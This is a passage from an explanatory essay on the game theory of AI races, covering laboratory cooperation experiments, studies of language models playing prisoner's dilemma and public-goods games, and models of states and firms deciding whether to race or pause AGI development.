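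These mistakes matter for the version of the rotation in which players slightly doubted one another, because each had some probability $\varepsilon$ of defecting for no good reason. In the five-player example, restraint broke down if $\varepsilon$ was above 8.5 per cent. The experiment suggests that $\varepsilon$ may be well above zero even among players with strong reasons to hold back, and that a long period of restraint doesn't necessarily reduce it.

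### Strategic uncertainty and group size

With a human opponent, players also have to guess what the other person will do. Economists call this strategic uncertainty. They often measure it by assuming that the other player either uses a trigger strategy or always defects, then calculating how likely the trigger strategy must be for cooperation to be worthwhile.

Take Duffy and colleagues' payoffs at $\delta = 0.7$, but with a human opponent. Against someone who uses the trigger strategy, doing the same brings 60 more than permanent defection (250 instead of 190). Against someone who always defects, it brings 15 less, because the player loses 15 in the first round and then defects too. If $p$ is the probability that the opponent uses the trigger strategy, a player should do the same if

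$$60p \ge 15(1-p),$$

so $p$ has to be at least 20 per cent. A choice between these two strategies is really a stag hunt, in which each player wants to match the other. Restraint is an equilibrium whenever $\delta$ is above 0.5, but slightly above that value it is a very risky choice.

In a larger group where cooperation succeeds only if everyone cooperates, the player has to be confident in each of the others. Suppose the player thinks each of them will cooperate with probability $p$, independently of the rest. With three others, $p^3$ has to be at least 0.2, so $p$ has to be at least about 58 per cent. The table gives the confidence a player needs in each of the others.

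| δ | 2 players | 4 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 74% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 58% | 84% |
| 0.85 | 7% | 41% | 74% |

The equilibrium threshold is 0.5 in all three columns. If it were all that mattered, the size of the group would make no difference.

In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2025) tested how group size affects cooperation. In each session, 24 people divided into groups of two, three, four, six and nine and played 21 games, with new groups each time. Players could change their choice at any moment, and a game lasted a minute on average. In every group, each player earned at a rate of 14 if all cooperated and 10 if all defected. The payoffs for a lone defector and a lone cooperator were also the same for every group size, so the threshold didn't vary either. Cooperation was nevertheless lower in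 larger groups. The effect was weaker with payoffs that made cooperation rarer overall.

This result is compatible with the finding in the last section that larger groups need less patience if the return per unit stays the same, because in that case full cooperation is also worth more in a larger group. Martinez-Martinez and Normann kept its value constant. They report mixed results from earlier public-goods experiments, most of which had a fixed number of rounds. One experiment with 1,110 people in groups of 10, 40 and 100 found a positive effect of group size. Another, with groups of four and eight, found a positive effect when the return per unit was low and a negative one when it was high. The larger gain from cooperation in a bigger group may sometimes outweigh the greater uncertainty.

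Martinez-Martinez and Normann also let some groups choose any level of cooperation between none and full. This strongly reduced cooperation, even though it could have let players build trust in small steps. The result is a problem for rules like Heitzig and colleagues' graduated repayments, which need contributions that can take any size. A simple ban may be easier for the parties to keep than a limit they can exceed by a little.

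In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2023) tested the measure by varying the number of players and the temptation to defect, raising one and lowering the other until the measure predicted no change. They also considered a version in which players expect the others to all cooperate or all defect, so group size should have no effect. Long-run behaviour best fitted the version in which players treat the others' choices as independent. Adding players reduced cooperation, and a smaller temptation largely made up for it. The measure therefore predicts cooperation better than the threshold alone, although it predicted players' first moves less accurately than whether cooperation lasted.

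In another version, success required only two of the four players to cooperate. The measure predicts less cooperation in this version because the players have to settle which two will cooperate. The results broadly agreed with this prediction. Players face the same difficulty with the threshold good in the last section, where three give and the fourth gets a free ride.

Letting players talk had the largest effect. Boczoń and colleagues chose a game in which lasting cooperation was below 1 per cent. When they let players exchange messages before the game, it rose to 80 per cent, and 95 per cent of players cooperated at the start. Talking had no such effect when the researchers lowered $\delta$ until cooperation was barely an equilibrium, if at all. Messages can apparently remove doubts about others' intentions, but they can't overcome a strong reason to defect.

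### Paying to punish

In these games, players can punish a defector only by defecting themselves. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested a more targeted punishment in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). Groups of four played a linear public-goods game with a return of 0.4 per unit, as in the invented example. In some rounds, players could see what each of the others had given and then pay to reduce a particular player's earnings.

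The public-goods game had a known last round, in which a selfish player has no reason to pay to punish others. By backward induction, selfish players should not punish or contribute in any round. But people did punish, mostly targeting players who gave less than the others, and contributions rose. In groups that stayed together, contributions came close to the maximum, whereas without punishment they fell over time. Some players seem to carry out threats that a selfish player would not.

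Punishment costs both the punisher and the punished money. *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (Gächter, Renner and Sefton, 2008) found that it left groups better off over fifty rounds but not over ten. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), players in some of the sixteen cities studied punished generous contributors about as heavily as free-riders, and the option to punish did little to increase cooperation there.

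Targeted fines avoid the weakness that Barrett identified in treaties, where countries punish a defector by giving up the benefits of cooperation themselves. But fines help only if the players agree on who deserves one. Large states also have plenty of opportunity to retaliate, which punished players in this experiment mostly lacked.

### Language models as players

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models play four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by undercutting the other's price. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which played both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

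In single games, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. This shows little about the models' own inclinations, since defecting is the correct way to follow that instruction. The more informative part of the study is what happened when Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules to make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. They tried several mechanisms:

- Under repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 0.8 after each round and saw the last three rounds.
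- Under reputation, players met new partners each round and saw their records. In one version they also saw the records of their partners' earlier partners.
- Under mediation, players could hand over their decision to a mediator with a published rule, such as cooperating only if everyone delegates.
- Under contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. The table shows average payoffs over the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers repeatedly increased the share of models that earned more and reduced the share of those that earned less.

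| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium. The large differences between them therefore confirm that language models may not reach a good equilibrium even when one exists. In the public-goods game, for example, the trigger strategy needs a $\delta$ of only 0.5, but GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3 often defected in the first round even when $\delta$ was 0.8.

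The most successful mechanisms are the hardest to reproduce between states. Contracts work because the game enforces the payments, and a mediator works because it can't depart from its published rule. Repetition needs no such outside authority, so its score of 0.59 is more relevant to restraint without enforcement. The near-perfect scores after selection are also hard to reproduce between states, because they depend on better cooperators replacing worse ones, which rival governments can't count on.

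The models also differed from people in how they responded to $\delta$. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, raising $\delta$ from 0.7 to 0.9 reduces the confidence a player needs in the other from 43 to 11 per cent. In people, a drop like that predicts more cooperation, but the models' behaviour under repetition hardly changed. Boczoń and colleagues found that simpler programs, learning algorithms of the kind companies use to set prices, reproduced the long-run results of their human players.

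Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, studied whether a model's behaviour depends on who it believes it is playing. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3-235B, in a public-goods game of twenty rounds. In each round, a model could give up to 10 points, and each point given returned 0.8 to both players. Long and Teplica told some models only that they were playing another AI agent, and falsely told others that they were playing themselves. They also told each model to favour the common good or its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction. They ran a hundred games for each combination.

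A selfish player has no reason to give anything in a game of known length, whoever the opponent is. But a player that believes its opponent reasons exactly as it does may expect both to make the same choice, which makes giving look better. When both models were instructed to be selfish, those that believed they were playing themselves gave about 2 to 3 points more per round. When both were instructed to favour the common good, those that believed they were playing themselves gave less.

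The first of these effects weakened when Long and Teplica repeated the experiment with reworded instructions, without asking for reasons or reminding the models of their opponent every round. The difference between selfish pairs shrank to less than 0.7 points and became negative for Llama 4 and Qwen3. The reminders may have caused part of the original effect, since Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes remarked on them with apparent suspicion. In a third experiment, four copies of the same model actually played each other. With instructions to favour the common good, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when told it was playing copies of itself, the reverse of the result in pairs.

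Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes a follow-up in which models received a score for how similar their opponent was to them. Cooperation generally rose with the score, but whether the score came from a meaningful test or was random made little difference. The models also tended to overestimate their similarity to other models. Cooperation on this basis would be easy to exploit, because an opponent would only have to claim to be similar.

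All the models named in the CoopEval and mirror experiments date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The ranking and the rates of cooperation may not hold for newer models. Tewolde describes the models in the follow-up only as current. He cautions that CoopEval tested particular versions of each mechanism, so other versions could change the ranking.

### From small stakes to an irreversible loss

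People in these experiments risked little. At worst, a player in a centipede game went home with less money than they might have had. Higher stakes seem to make people more likely to stop immediately, since the rate rose from 7 to 15 per cent when McKelvey and Palfrey increased the payoffs. But Levitt and colleagues offered up to $256 and saw almost no immediate stops, so it would be rash to extend the trend to stakes thousands of times larger.

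Laboratory players also get to practise, while governments deciding on a dangerous technology may get only one attempt. The measure of strategic uncertainty works best for people who have already played many games. It isn't clear whether inexperience makes restraint more or less likely. Inexperienced players pass for longer in the centipede game, but they make more of the pointless mistakes that Duffy and colleagues observed. Governments and firms have advisers and more time to think, which could reduce such mistakes, but they change leaders and disagree internally.

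Comparisons between treatments probably carry over to governments better than the cooperation rates themselves. A government is unlikely to cooperate exactly as often as a student, but it too will find it harder to trust nine others than one, and it has the same reason to talk to them first. However, these comparisons come from games in which everyone learned what the others had done.

Average cooperation rates are also misleading when a loss is irreversible. A player who holds back on 95 per cent of turns looks very cooperative in an experiment, where an occasional defection loses a few points and the next game starts afresh. If a single defection causes the irreversible loss, a group of such players has only about a 36 per cent chance of getting through twenty turns. People who knew they were in this position might be far more careful than students playing for a few dollars, but no experiment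 with affordable stakes can measure how much more.

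## Which game the AI race is

Governments and AI companies have to estimate their payoffs, unlike players in a laboratory, who can read theirs off a screen. What restraint would require depends on those estimates. It needs enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma, only assurance that others will also hold back in a stag hunt, and neither if racing never benefits the racer.

### Two countries and a superintelligence

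The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on his own behalf, gives an example in which two countries can each rush to build a superintelligence, an AI system much more capable than people. Each country puts the chance of human extinction at 50 per cent if it alone rushes, 60 per cent if its rival builds the system first, and 10 per cent if neither rushes.

Carlsmith doesn't attach values to the outcomes, so the values here are invented. The country's own victory is worth 1, the rival's victory 0.2 and extinction 0. If neither country rushes and humanity survives, they live under a shared order worth $s$. If both rush, each has an even chance of coming first. The country's expected payoffs are then:

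- Rushing alone is worth $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$.
- Holding back while the rival rushes is worth $0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$.
- If both rush, the country gets 0.5 half the time and 0.08 the other half, an average of 0.29.
- If both hold back, each gets $0.9s$.

If its rival rushes, the country should rush too, because rushing yields 0.29 and holding back yields 0.08. If its rival holds back, the country should hold back only if $0.9s$ is more than 0.5, which means $s$ above about 0.56. Both countries prefer joint restraint to joint rushing if $0.9s$ is more than 0.29, which means $s$ above about 0.32. So the game is a prisoner's dilemma for $s$ between about 0.32 and 0.56, and a stag hunt above that range. Below it, the game is a deadlock, in which both countries would rather rush than hold back together.

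The last column of the table shows how confident the country must be that its rival will hold back before it is worthwhile to do the same. With $s = 0.6$, for example, holding back gains 0.04 if the rival does the same and loses 0.21 if it doesn't.

| Value of the shared order | Payoff if both hold back | Game | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.27 | Deadlock | None is enough |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | Prisoner's dilemma | None is enough |
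| 0.6 | 0.54 | Stag hunt | 84% |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | Stag hunt | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | Stag hunt | 34% |

Carlsmith assumes that the shared order's value is between those of the two victories. At the halfway point, $s = 0.6$, the game is only just a stag hunt. If the country thought all three extinction risks were a tenth smaller, rushing alone would be worth 0.55 and joint restraint 0.546, so the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. With $s = 0.8$, the risks could be half as large and the game would still be a stag hunt.

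The values also make defeat almost as bad as extinction. A country that saw extinction as much worse than defeat, and valued it at −0.8, would get 0.1 from rushing alone and $0.9s - 0.08$ from joint restraint. The game would then be a stag hunt whenever the shared order was better than the rival's victory.

If both countries reason this way, each believes its own system would be safer, and they can't both be right. If they agreed the risk was 55 per cent whoever came first, rushing alone would be worth 0.45, and the game would become a stag hunt at $s = 0.5$ instead of 0.56. When $s$ is between those two values, the dilemma exists only because both countries are overconfident.

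Carlsmith also describes a case in which holding back is the only rational choice. This can happen if a second rush adds to the danger of the first. Suppose that both systems get built when both countries rush, and that each could cause extinction independently of the other. The chance of survival is then $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. If the rival's victory is worth 0.4 instead of 0.2, joining the rush is worth 0.14 and staying out is worth 0.16. With $s = 0.6$, the country should hold back whatever the rival does.

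A single round can give the wrong idea of which game the players are in. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player gets 2 per round if both develop unsafely and 1 if both develop safely. If only one develops unsafely, that player gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6. Taken alone, each round is therefore a deadlock, in which the players would gain nothing by agreeing to be safe. However, a player who develops unsafely also builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Once the risk is above about 13 per cent, both would be better off if both were safe, even though unsafe development still has the higher payoff in every round.

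### What a lead is worth

Much of the later work on AI races starts from *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes their model as a one-shot race between firms that differ in capability, meaning how fast they could develop the technology without safety precautions. A disaster gives every firm a payoff of 0, so they all want the winner to take precautions. But each firm also wants to win, and precautions slow it down.

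The simplest case has two firms, with the leader ahead by $\Delta$. A firm that chooses a safety level $q$ gives up $q$ of its speed and, if it wins, avoids disaster with probability $q$. A safe winner gets 1, and the loser then gets $1-e$, where $e$ measures how much the firms mind losing to each other. If the leader chooses $q$, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than $q-\Delta$. Overtaking is worth about $q-\Delta$ to the follower, and accepting defeat is worth $(1-e)q$. The follower therefore accepts defeat as long as

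$$q \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses this limit. With an invented lead of 0.3 and $e = 1$, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If the loser keeps half the value of winning, so that $e = 0.5$, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6 without losing, and the risk falls to 40 per cent. If the firms are level, neither can choose a safety level above zero without losing.

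### Whether more rivals make it worse

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

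Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In an invented example, reaching AGI safely is worth 10 to the winner, and every firm loses 30 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, the winner can expect $8 - 6 = 2$. If more competition raises the risk to 30 per cent, the winner can expect $7 - 9 = -2$, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival wins at the same risk, the firm can expect −9, so it keeps racing. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a firm that dropped out would suffer the catastrophe anyway.

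In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that can credibly commit to slower and safer development leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. The trap therefore differs somewhat from a prisoner's dilemma, where a player who commits to restraint gets exploited. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI in the model, but in a market below the critical size it also makes AGI safer when it arrives, which complicates the case for restricting resources.

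Polborn (2025), one of the three economists, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of rivals. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each player chooses how few restrictions to put on its technology. A catastrophe happens if the least restricted technology crosses a threshold that nobody knows in advance. Otherwise, the players compete for a prize, and those with fewer restrictions are more likely to win.

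Safety in this model is a weakest-link good, like Hirshleifer's sea wall, but the players are also rivals. A player who is more careful than the least careful one gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. In any equilibrium where no player randomises, all players therefore choose the same level of restriction. Having no restrictions is always an equilibrium. Whether a safer one exists depends only on the player who values victory most.

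In Polborn's numerical example, the most eager player values victory at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe. With two players, if fewer restrictions bring a moderate advantage, the safest equilibrium has a 6.7 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the advantage is ten times as decisive, the risk is about 42 per cent.

Adding players reduces these risks because a small loosening is less likely to win the prize against many rivals, while the player's own loss from a catastrophe stays the same. With the moderate advantage, Polborn's formula gives 6.1 per cent for three players and 2.6 per cent for ten. The figure for ten is too low because the formula rules out only small deviations, and a player at that level of risk would gain by doubling it. Ruling out large deviations as well raises the figure to about 3.4 per cent, which is still lower than with two players.

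The two models give different results because they represent competition differently. In the first, adding firms splits a fixed pool of resources and makes each firm favour speed. In the second, a firm loses nothing directly by loosening restrictions, but doing so is less effective when it has more rivals. Merging the AI industry into two companies would therefore look sensible in the first model and dangerous in the second.

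Neither model depends on the players being indifferent to disaster. Nor does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which finds a "suicide region" where two rivals race to deploy AGI despite the risk of shared ruin. Each rival fully counts its own loss from ruin, $D$, but not the other's, so it weighs only half of their combined loss, $2D$. This is the usual public-goods problem. Sharing enough of the prize with the loser would eliminate the region.

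### States that accelerate or pause

RAND's model is the simplest that treats the race as a contest between states. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so gets $A$ and the other gets a smaller payoff, $B$. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to come first. If just one accelerates, the other's chance of coming first is only $x$. Both countries lose $c$ if either accelerates, because acceleration makes AGI more dangerous for everyone.

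A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to $1-x$. It gains $(0.5-x)(A-B)$ and loses $c$. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c,$$

and a coordination game, in fact a stag hunt, if $c$ is larger. With the invented values $A = 10$, $B = 4$ and $x = 0.2$, the gain is 1.8. If $c$ is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If $c$ is 3, each prefers to match the other.

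Acceleration by both countries is an equilibrium however large $c$ is. This follows from the assumption that a second country's acceleration adds no risk. Once its rival has accelerated, the risk is already present, and a country has reason to improve its own chances by accelerating too. Carlsmith's last case shows that this can change if the second country's acceleration brings a danger of its own.

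In the stag hunt, the confidence a country needs that its rival will hold back is the gain from accelerating divided by $c$, which in the example is $1.8/3$, or 60 per cent. Doubling $c$ would lower it to 30 per cent. Greater danger, which raises $c$, therefore makes restraint easier even after the game has stopped being a prisoner's dilemma. This requires both countries to recognise the danger, which is an assumption of the model. Abraham and colleagues argue that cooperation would also need ways to share information and verify commitments.

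A second RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), is more pessimistic. It starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Adding powerful new weapons, the option of a preemptive strike, or Root's repeated-game dynamics makes matters worse, although the folk theorem might lead one to expect repetition to help. The prospects for cooperation improve only when Root adds existential risks that build up over time.

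In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) set out to show that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Several of them are at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two have ties to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

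The model has a frontrunner and a laggard, which each decide whether to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of coming first, but a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the system. Pausing is temporary and removes this risk. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the loser gets $1-W$; otherwise, both states lose $C$. The parameter $\sigma$ measures technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less leading or racing affects who wins.

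Let $q = 0.85$ be the safety level of a state that races, let $B = (1-q)/\sigma$, and let $L$ be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. A state prefers to pause against a pausing rival if

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-q}\left(1-e^{-B}\right)L - 1,$$

and against a racing rival if

$$C \ge \frac{qW}{1-q}\left(e^{B}-1\right)L - 1.$$

The table applies these formulas to two equally capable states, for which $L$ is one half.

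| Assumptions | Joint pause becomes stable when C reaches | Joint racing stops being stable when C reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 per cent, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if a loss of control is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption, and it includes the prisoner's dilemma. If the ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, the world is Trust, which is a stag hunt. Above 8.9 it is Safe Harmony, where each state pauses whatever the other does. More uncertainty or a smaller prize lowers both thresholds.

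The fourth world, Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. Suppose the winner takes all, $\sigma$ is 0.1, and the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. For values of $C$ between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Above 3.6 both pause, and below 1.4 both race. In Subversion, the frontrunner gains little from the laggard's assurances, since the laggard has an incentive to break them.

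Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent risk on surveys of AI researchers, which they admit are very uncertain, but they assume that a state that pauses creates no risk. The results depend on this generous assumption. In Carlsmith's example, going slowly still leaves a 10 per cent chance of extinction. A similar remaining risk here would make pausing less attractive.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control as very harmful, which would move the world towards Trust or Safe Harmony. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed in 2023, and the new national institutes for AI safety. These are evidence of concern, but they don't show how governments weigh it against winning the race. The trend has also been uneven, since President Trump revoked another of their examples, President Biden's 2023 executive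 order on AI safety, in January 2025.

### When rivals can respond

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed $g$, expressed as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits. Firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means keeping level with safety research. A firm's profits grow at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrink at rate $\beta$ with its rival's, and $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$.

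The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which summarises the risk of disaster per unit of time if the firms race from a safe starting point:

- Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain permanent pacing.
- Between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above $(1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

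In one of their examples, $\alpha$ is 2, $\beta$ is 1 and $g$ is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. With a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, each firm gets 0.40 per unit of current profit if both pace forever, but only 0.345 if both race. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340, slightly less than if it raced too, so neither firm can escape a race by slowing down alone. Faster safety research lowers both limits, to 0.1 and 0.2 at $g = 0.9$.

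None of these three cases is a prisoner's dilemma. Below the lower limit, both firms prefer joint racing to joint pacing, so the game is a deadlock. Above it, they can sustain pacing. A firm that breaks away from a pacing rival would gain if the rival did not respond, but the rival sees the move and can respond at once. In a single round, the same firms could easily face a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends on each firm being able to see what the other has built, and pacing becomes harder to sustain when new capabilities stay hidden for a while.

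The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. A deadlock between them may therefore be terrible for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also cared about the harm to society.

### The dispute over the label

People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma usually argue that a country that stops will fall behind one that doesn't. After the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute objected that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. Roussel and colleagues report that the think tank cited the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had just announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with investments of over $53 billion.

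This shows that a country would lose by holding back alone, but that is also true in a stag hunt. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if a country would also want to race when its rival had verifiably stopped. Carlsmith, like Roussel and colleagues, argues that it might not, because racing alone still risks catastrophe. They think countries that understood the danger would keep a joint pause out of self-interest, and the difficulty would be assuring each other that they were keeping it.

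The best reply is that some parties don't see the danger or want victory too much. Suppose a government puts the risk of extinction at 5 per cent no matter who rushes, or if nobody does, and thinks it would win a race 70 per cent of the time. With the values from the start of the section and $s = 0.6$, joint racing is worth about 0.72 to it and joint restraint only 0.57. It is in a deadlock and would reject a treaty even if it were sure the other side would comply. Its rival may believe all of Carlsmith's numbers and still have to race, because holding back alone is worth only 0.08 to it. Carlsmith accepts this point and says a party that doubts the risk can make the situation worse than either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

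Beliefs about the risk can have very little basis. The physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, had to consider whether a bomb might set off a reaction that would destroy life on Earth. As Polborn recounts, Compton first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any such chance. He later settled on a limit of about three in a million. The calculated risk was slightly lower, and the project went ahead. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model.

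Estimates for AI are no firmer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that put the risk of catastrophe at 75 per cent at full speed and about 40 per cent under strict safety rules. It treats 75 per cent as the upper end of a range and also uses 25 per cent. With the values above and $s = 0.6$, risks of 75 and 40 per cent make the race a stag hunt, because racing alone is worth 0.25 and joint restraint is worth 0.36. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, racing alone is worth 0.75. Joint restraint is worth at most 0.6, even if it removes all the danger, so the race is then a prisoner's dilemma.

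Public statements also leave open which game the companies are playing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of frontier AI, and Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of several other American AI companies soon voiced support. If these executives were sincere, their companies are not in a deadlock. But they could still be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company wants everyone to slow down but would race even if the others slowed down.

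There is no good reason to treat the prisoner's dilemma as the default, since it requires payoffs within a particular range and nobody knows whether the real ones fall there. The stag hunt is no better established, because it depends on what rival governments believe. Carlsmith warns that assuming a rival will defect can cause it to defect. How much this assumption matters depends on whether the rival can see and respond to what a country does. In the example with $s = 0.6$, a country had to be 84 per cent sure that a rival choosing independently would hold back before it was worth holding back itself. Suppose instead that the rival moves second, and will either match the country's choice or rush regardless. Rushing then always leads to a race, which is worth 0.29, while holding back is worth 0.54 if the rival matches and 0.08 if it doesn't. The country should hold back if it is at least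 46 per cent sure that the rival will match it.

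## Hidden defection and an approaching end

A country that holds back in the hope that its rival will match it needs the rival to see what it does and to have time to respond before the race is over. Trigger strategies in repeated games depend on the same two conditions. AI development may provide neither, because a developer can hide a training run and whoever builds AGI first may end the game.

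### How much detection restraint needs

Suppose two rivals have agreed to hold back. A party that secretly defects for one period gains $g$. If the other party detects the defection, which happens with probability $q$, it returns to racing permanently, and the defector loses $l$ in every later period. An undetected defection has no later consequences.

As before, the discount factor combines patience with the chance that the game goes on. Here $\beta$ is the part that reflects patience, and the arrival hazard $h$ is the chance in each period that AGI arrives and the game ends, so $\delta = \beta(1-h)$. The losses after detection add up to $\delta l + \delta^2 l + \dots = \delta l/(1-\delta)$, and the defector suffers them with probability $q$. Restraint therefore holds if

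$$g \le \frac{q\,\delta\,l}{1-\delta}, \qquad \delta = \beta(1-h).$$

A party that plans to keep defecting until the other notices faces the same condition, because it takes the same gamble in every period. The table uses the invented values $g = 3$, $l = 1$ and $\beta = 0.95$.

| Arrival hazard per period | δ | Lowest detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 16% |
| 5% | 0.90 | 32% |
| 10% | 0.86 | 51% |
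| 15% | 0.81 | 72% |
| 20% | 0.76 | 95% |
| 25% | 0.71 | Not even 100% is enough |

If the chance of the game ending in any given period is above about 21 per cent, even certain detection doesn't deter a defector, because it expects too few periods of punishment.

Detection doesn't help parties in a deadlock. They lose nothing when the agreement collapses, so $l$ is zero or negative and no $q$ is high enough to deter defection. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* makes the same point about how rivals could monitor each other's chips, arguing that verification can't give them a common interest they lack.

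The length of a period also matters, because it is the time the other side needs to notice a defection and respond. If that takes a year and the hazard is 21 per cent a year, detection has to be practically certain. If the same rivals can check and respond every quarter, the hazard is about 6 per cent per quarter. A 22 per cent chance of detection per quarter is then enough, assuming that defecting for a quarter brings a quarter of the gain from defecting for a year. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that agreements based on verification are more stable than they look. A party can abandon such an agreement suddenly, but its rival can do the same once it detects the defection, so it is hard for the defector to build a large lead.

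A hazard that rises over time undermines restraint more than the table suggests. Suppose each period on its own is a prisoner's dilemma, the hazard is 5 per cent now, and both parties know that it will jump to 25 per cent in period ten and stay there. Restraint will fail in period ten regardless of what came before, so each party defects in period nine because it has no future restraint to lose, and the agreement unravels as in a game with a known last turn. Restraint can survive if nobody knows when the jump will come, although a 10 per cent chance of a jump in each period lowers $\delta$ from 0.90 to 0.81 and raises the required detection probability from 32 to 69 per cent.

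### False alarms

Evidence can also point to a defection that never happened. Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984) studied this problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, using the example of a cartel whose members agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not the others' output, so a low price may mean either that somebody cheated or that demand was weak. In Green and Porter's equilibrium, whenever the price falls below an agreed level, the firms compete normally for a while and then restrict output again.

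No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium, and every firm can work that out, so when the price drops they know weak demand is the reason. They have to compete anyway, because if they ignored low prices, cheating would be safe and they would all start to cheat. Firms that have kept the agreement therefore go through occasional price wars.

The same problem affects an agreement between AI rivals. Suppose an alarm goes off with probability $q$ if someone has defected and with probability $f$ if nobody has, and that any alarm ends the agreement for good. Even if both parties comply, restraint lasts only until the first false alarm, so its value shrinks by a factor of $\delta(1-f)$ per period. Defecting raises the chance of an alarm from $f$ to $q$. The condition becomes

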